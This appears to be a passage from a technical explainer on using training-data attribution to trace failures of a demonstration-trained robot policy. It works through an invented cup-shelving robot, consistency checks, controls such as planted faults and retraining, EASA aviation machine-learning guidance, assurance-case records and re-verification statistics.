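Even without ground truth, researchers can check whether a method gives consistent results. Lee and colleagues ranked the 80 demonstrations from their banana-moving experiment with three seeds and measured the agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical. QoQ scored 0.77, Flow Retrieval 0.70 and Behavior Retrieval 0.33.

Three unrelated rankings give a W of about 0.33, not 0, so W is easier to interpret when converted to the average rank correlation between two seeds, $(3W-1)/2$. This is 0.66 for QoQ, 0.55 for Flow Retrieval and about zero for Behavior Retrieval, whose rankings were therefore no more consistent than random ones.

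A correlation of 0.66 is useful for curation but still leaves a lot of disagreement between seeds. Lee and colleagues kept the top 40 of the 80 demonstrations. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the top 40 from two seeds would share about 29 demonstrations, compared with 20 by chance. About a quarter of the chosen demonstrations would therefore change with the seed, and the order near the top could also change.

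Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Ranking the demonstrations by length would give a W of 1, because the lengths never change. High agreement rules out only random variation in the method as a source of error. Low agreement is a reason to stop, because a ranking that changes with the seed can't identify the cause of a failure.

### Controls for a trustworthy study

Nautiyal's checklist was written for reinforcement learning in language models, but most of it also applies to robots. Together with the problems above, it suggests these controls:

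- **A planted cause that retraining confirms.** Researchers add a known fault to the demonstrations and show that removing it fixes the policy, while removing the same number of random demonstrations does not. Only then do they ask whether the scores find it.
- **Simple rankings as competitors.** The method should beat rankings by gradient size, recording length, training loss and resemblance to the failure. Otherwise the scores may contain nothing beyond those properties.
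- **Room for a result.** Before setting a threshold for success, researchers calculate what chance and a perfect method would each achieve. If the two are close, the test cannot distinguish good methods from bad ones.
- **Coverage of the relevant weights.** If the method uses only some layers or a compressed gradient, researchers check that the planted fault still leaves a signal there.
- **Queries from real failures.** The states and actions to explain should come from runs in which the robot failed. A scene that somebody arranged to look like the failure may lead to different demonstrations.
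- **Repeated runs.** Researchers train several policies, collect separate sets of rollouts for each, and report how often the list of suspects changes.
- **Predictions in advance.** They write down the direction and approximate size of the change that the scores predict for several subsets, including whole groups such as one operator's data, and then retrain. This also exposes a reversed sign.

A basic version of the study is feasible for the cup robot. Engineers could plant a fault that lowers the success rate by 20 points, then train policies on all the data, on the data without the most suspect demonstrations, and on the data without an equal number of random demonstrations. With five training runs per dataset and 50 rollouts of each policy, the study takes 15 training runs and 750 rollouts, or about two hours of robot motion plus the time for resets. If the success rate is near 50% and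 training runs vary by 6.4 points, as they did for Octo-Small, the standard error of a difference between two datasets is about 6 points, so a 20-point effect would be easy to detect. Detecting a five-point fault with the same certainty would take 16 times as many training runs and rollouts, which is realistic only in a simulator.

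## Use as traceability evidence in an assurance case

Before a robot works near people, its developer usually has to convince an assessor that it is safe enough. Safety engineers rely on traceability for much of this. They link each requirement to the part of the system that implements it and to the test that checks it, so they can trace a failed test back to the part at fault. With a policy trained on demonstrations, they can't link a requirement to a specific part that implements it. Li and colleagues suggest that attribution could help engineers build safety cases for certifying learned controllers, but their experiments do not include such a case.

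### Where the chain breaks

Suppose a conventional program controls the cup robot, and one requirement is that the lowest point of the cup must be 1 cm above the shelf edge before the gripper moves forward. A programmer writes a line of code that calculates the lift height, and a tester measures the clearance at each shelf. If a cup hits the edge, an investigator can trace the failed test to the requirement and then to the line of code, and may find that the line uses the wrong shelf height. The investigator can also use these links to find code that doesn't correspond to any requirement, which might do something nobody asked for.

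With a trained policy, the requirement and the test still exist, but no line of code sets the lift height and the training loss doesn't include the requirement. Checking the recordings doesn't help, because all 200 cup demonstrations satisfy the requirement. The policy breaks it by combining operator C's low lift with the other two operators' upright cup.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) makes the general point that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. It adds that requirements passed down from the system to its parts may not fully describe that behaviour.

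### What an assurance case is

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use under stated conditions. Engineers often call it a safety case when it concerns safety. The main claim for the cup robot might be that it can fill these shelves without endangering people nearby. More specific claims support it, such as "cups rarely fall", "nobody can stand under the shelves" and "the team has corrected the causes of known failures". Each claim needs its own evidence, such as test results, a drawing of a barrier or an investigation report.

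The case must also address evidence against it. If a cup falls during a trial, the team must explain the fall or weaken its claims. Attribution can provide evidence about whether the team has found and corrected the cause of a known failure. It doesn't measure how often cups fall, so it can't support the claim that they rarely do.

### What EASA asks for

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in safety-related aviation systems, which serves as guidance for developers until formal rules exist. Its central idea is learning assurance, a set of development and checking steps meant to ensure that a learned component performs its function at a stated level within defined operating conditions.

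These steps follow a W shape. In conventional development, engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through the tests, forming a V. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) explains that an earlier report in the same project adapted this V to machine learning. In the W, engineers manage the data, train the model and verify it, then implement the trained model on its final hardware and verify it again.

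Several objectives in Issue 02 concern the links between data, model and behaviour:

| Objective | What the developer must be able to show | For the cup robot |
|---|---|---|
| Data traceability (DA-04, DM-07) | where the data came from and every operation on it | operator, date and edits for each recording |
| Configuration management (CM-01) | the exact data and tools behind the released model | the version of the 200-demonstration dataset |
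| Reproducible training (LM-07) | that the training process gives repeatable results | similar success rates from repeated training runs |
| Stable learning (LM-11) | how changes in the data or the random starting weights affect training | the spread between policies trained on altered data |
| Operational recording (EXP-09) | the inputs and outputs before an accident | camera images and commands from the failed run |

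None of the learning-assurance or post-operation explainability objectives requires a developer to trace a failure to the particular training data that produced the behaviour. The data objectives link the trained model to its sources, and the recording objective links an accident to what the model received and did.

The objective on stable learning comes closest to requiring attribution. EASA suggests testing how replaced data points or label errors affect behaviour. But the developer only has to show that training as a whole is not too sensitive to such changes, and does not have to identify which examples caused which behaviour.

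Attribution could still count as an explanation method. EASA wants developers to identify who needs explanations of the system, and it names safety investigators among the likely audience. Its example methods for explaining a single output include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most. Such a map might show that the policy relied on the shelf edge, but not which demonstrations taught it to lift the cup too little. EASA calls this list of methods illustrative and expects new techniques, so a developer could propose attribution.

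The requirements are weaker for models that somebody else trained. When a developer uses a finished commercial model, EASA applies the data-management objectives only to the test data and lets the developer rely on the supplier's documentation for much of the training process. When a developer fine-tunes an existing model, the objectives cover the fine-tuning data, and the base model needs version control and documentation. A team with a fine-tuned VLA could therefore have a full history of its 200 demonstrations but only a version number and documentation for the pretrained model. Neither these records nor attribution would then trace the pretraining data, which attribution studies of VLAs have not scored.

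### Where the rules stand in late 2026

EASA is turning its guidance into regulation in stages. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to EASA's page on the proposal, the specifications respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning and generative AI to follow. Behaviour cloning is supervised learning, so the current proposal should cover it, but a VLA built on a generative model may not be covered until the proposal is extended.

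AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to incorporate the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's September 2026 list of recent work includes the first notice but not the second.

In June 2026 EASA also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Issue 02 covers only systems that assist people or work in a team with them. A cup robot that runs unattended would count as advanced automation if it were an aviation system.

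EASA's rules don't apply to an ordinary cup robot, and documents for other sectors may not share the gap in Issue 02. A robot maker would need to check the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, and a carmaker would need to check ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI safety in road vehicles. The University of York's AMLAS method explains how to build assurance cases for machine-learned components. For aviation, the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been developing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983. In Issue 02, EASA said it would refine its own guidance as that work progressed.

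### What an attribution record contains

Without a requirement to follow, a developer has to decide what to write down. The aim is to let another engineer repeat the analysis and disagree with it. In an invented case, the cup robot drops a cup at the middle shelf during run 37 of a trial. The team's record could look like this:

| Entry | What the team records |
|---|---|
| Failed run | starting position, images and commands of run 37, with the low lift at second 4 |
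| Policy | a fingerprint of the weights file, the training code and the random seed |
| Training data | the dataset version and the source of all 200 recordings |
| Query | the actions from second 3.5 to second 4.5 |
| Method and settings | action influence, 4,000-number projection, 64 noise draws per moment, damping, and the meaning of a positive score |
| Ranking | all 200 scores; 14 of the top 20 recordings are C's |
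| Comparison | ranking by gradient size alone puts 6 of C's recordings in the top 20 |
| Suspected cause | C's low lift at the middle and top shelves, in 25 recordings |
| Retraining | three policies for each of three datasets |
| Repeat tests | 40 attempts per policy from the starting position of run 37 |
| Wider tests | success at every shelf, old policy against new |
| Decision | what the team changed, why, and who approved it |

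When the team releases the policy, it has to save the entries that are impossible to recover later, including the weights, the random seeds and the exact dataset. It can also save the projected gradients of all 30,000 recorded moments, which take up about 480 MB at 4,000 numbers per moment. If the robot fails months later, the engineers only have to compute gradients for the failed run.

EASA reminds developers that collected data may be personal data, and notes that official accident investigations aim to prevent accidents, not to establish the responsibility of individuals. Operator C did nothing wrong, and the record does not need to name them, because an engineer can repeat the analysis from the recording numbers and a coded operator label.

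### One failure from start to finish

The scores and the team's inspection point to the 25 recordings in which C uses the low lift at the middle and top shelves. The 15 recordings at the bottom shelf stay, because nobody else demonstrated that shelf. The team trains policies on three datasets, counting the failed policy as one of the three trained on all the data, and repeats the start of run 37 with each:

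| Training data | Falls in 40 attempts, per policy | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 recordings | 12, 14, 10 | 36 of 120 |
| Without the 25 suspects | 2, 4, 1 | 7 of 120 |
| Without 25 others, chosen at random | 13, 9, 11 | 33 of 120 |

This took eight new training runs and 360 attempts, or about an hour of robot motion plus resets. The results for the suspects don't overlap with the others, so the group of 25 very probably made this fall more likely. The record should claim no more than that, because some of the 25 may be harmless and the policy still drops the cup in about 6% of attempts from this position.

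Next the team tests the old policy and one of the new ones on 100 cups, 20 of them at the bottom shelf. Overall successes rise from 80 to 86, but bottom-shelf successes fall from 18 to 13. The new policy has seen fewer examples of tilting and sliding a cup, although the number of bottom-shelf recordings hasn't changed, so a check that only counts recordings per shelf would have missed the problem. With only 20 bottom-shelf cups, the drop could also be chance, but the team can't assume that.

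The engineers record 15 more demonstrations at the bottom shelf and train again. This gives them a third policy, with a different dataset, and they have to repeat the tests.

### Verifying the policy again

In conventional software, traceability limits the work needed after a correction. If a programmer changes the line that calculates the lift height, traceability links show which requirements depend on it and which tests to repeat. When the training data for a policy changes, retraining alters nearly all the policy's weights, so any behaviour can be affected.

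EASA lists the objectives that apply again when a developer reuses an approved model in a new installation, application or development environment, or on a new computing platform. Removing training data is not one of these situations. But if the developer only moves to a newer version of the training software and keeps the same data, the objectives on training, performance, stability and robustness all apply again, so it would be hard to argue that fewer should apply after deleting 25 recordings.

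The old test data may not be usable either. EASA warns that correcting the data after verification can invalidate the test set and require a new, independent one. If the cup team uses the starting position of run 37 and the shelf tests to choose its changes, good results on those tests will partly reflect that choice. The final tests need starting positions that the team did not use in the investigation.

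If the assurance case claims that the failure rate is below $p$, and the new policy never fails in $n$ independent tests, then 95% confidence requires

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

To show a failure rate below 1 in 100, the team needs 299 runs without a failure, or 473 runs in total if one fails. For a rate below 1 in 1,000, it needs 2,995 runs without a failure, which is about 8.3 hours of motion at ten seconds per run. Knowing why the old policy failed does not change these numbers. The cup robot still fails in 14 of 100 runs, far above both targets.

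Attribution may help the engineers decide which tests to run first. If they score the 25 suspect recordings against successful runs at every shelf, they might find that these recordings also support the slide at the bottom shelf, and test there first. But near-zero scores at the other shelves wouldn't justify skipping those tests, because the estimates can be wrong about whether the recordings matter there.

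### Whether an assessor should want the record

An assessor could reasonably ask for test results and nothing else. Tests measure the behaviour that matters and don't depend on approximating quantities such as the inverse Hessian. An attribution ranking that hasn't been checked by retraining is only a hypothesis, and a detailed list of 200 scores can make it look better supported than it is. EASA also notes that theoretical bounds on how far performance can drop on unseen data are often too loose to be useful for large neural networks, so assurance relies mainly on testing.

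A programmer could also correct run 37 more simply, by adding a conventional check that stops the gripper unless the lowest point of the cup is at least 1 cm above the shelf edge. The team could trace that code to a requirement and a test in the usual way, and could keep the old policy. The check requires a reliable measurement of the cup's position, and a robot that stops has not put the cup on the shelf. Still, the check may be stronger evidence that the cup won't fall than any change to the data. Agia likewise treats attribution as one of several reliability mechanisms, alongside runtime monitors that detect impending failures.

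Testing alone covers only the situations somebody thought to test. A fall in service shows that the tests missed something. If the team retrains on a different selection of data until the tests pass, the assessor can't tell whether the team removed the cause or got lucky with a new policy. The replay experiment above is much better evidence that the team removed the cause. It also gives the team a documented reason for deleting 25 successful recordings. Without that reason, the deletion would look arbitrary or like an attempt to tune the data to the tests.

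The assessor has to trust the attribution method less if the team retrained the policy. For AI-based tools used by aviation organisations, EASA's September 2026 paper proposes that a tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The same reasoning suits attribution software. In the cup example, the retraining and the replays test the suspicion directly, so a faulty method would have wasted time but not made the conclusion wrong. If the record stops at the ranking, the conclusion depends entirely on the software, and nobody has yet shown that such rankings are accurate for individual robot demonstrations.

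The record can also help engineers check policies other than the one that failed. If the company trained a second robot on some of the same 25 recordings, the company's data records will show that, and the engineers can test the second robot for low lifts before it drops anything. They shouldn't delete the recordings from the second robot's training data without testing, because the same demonstration can harm one policy and help another.
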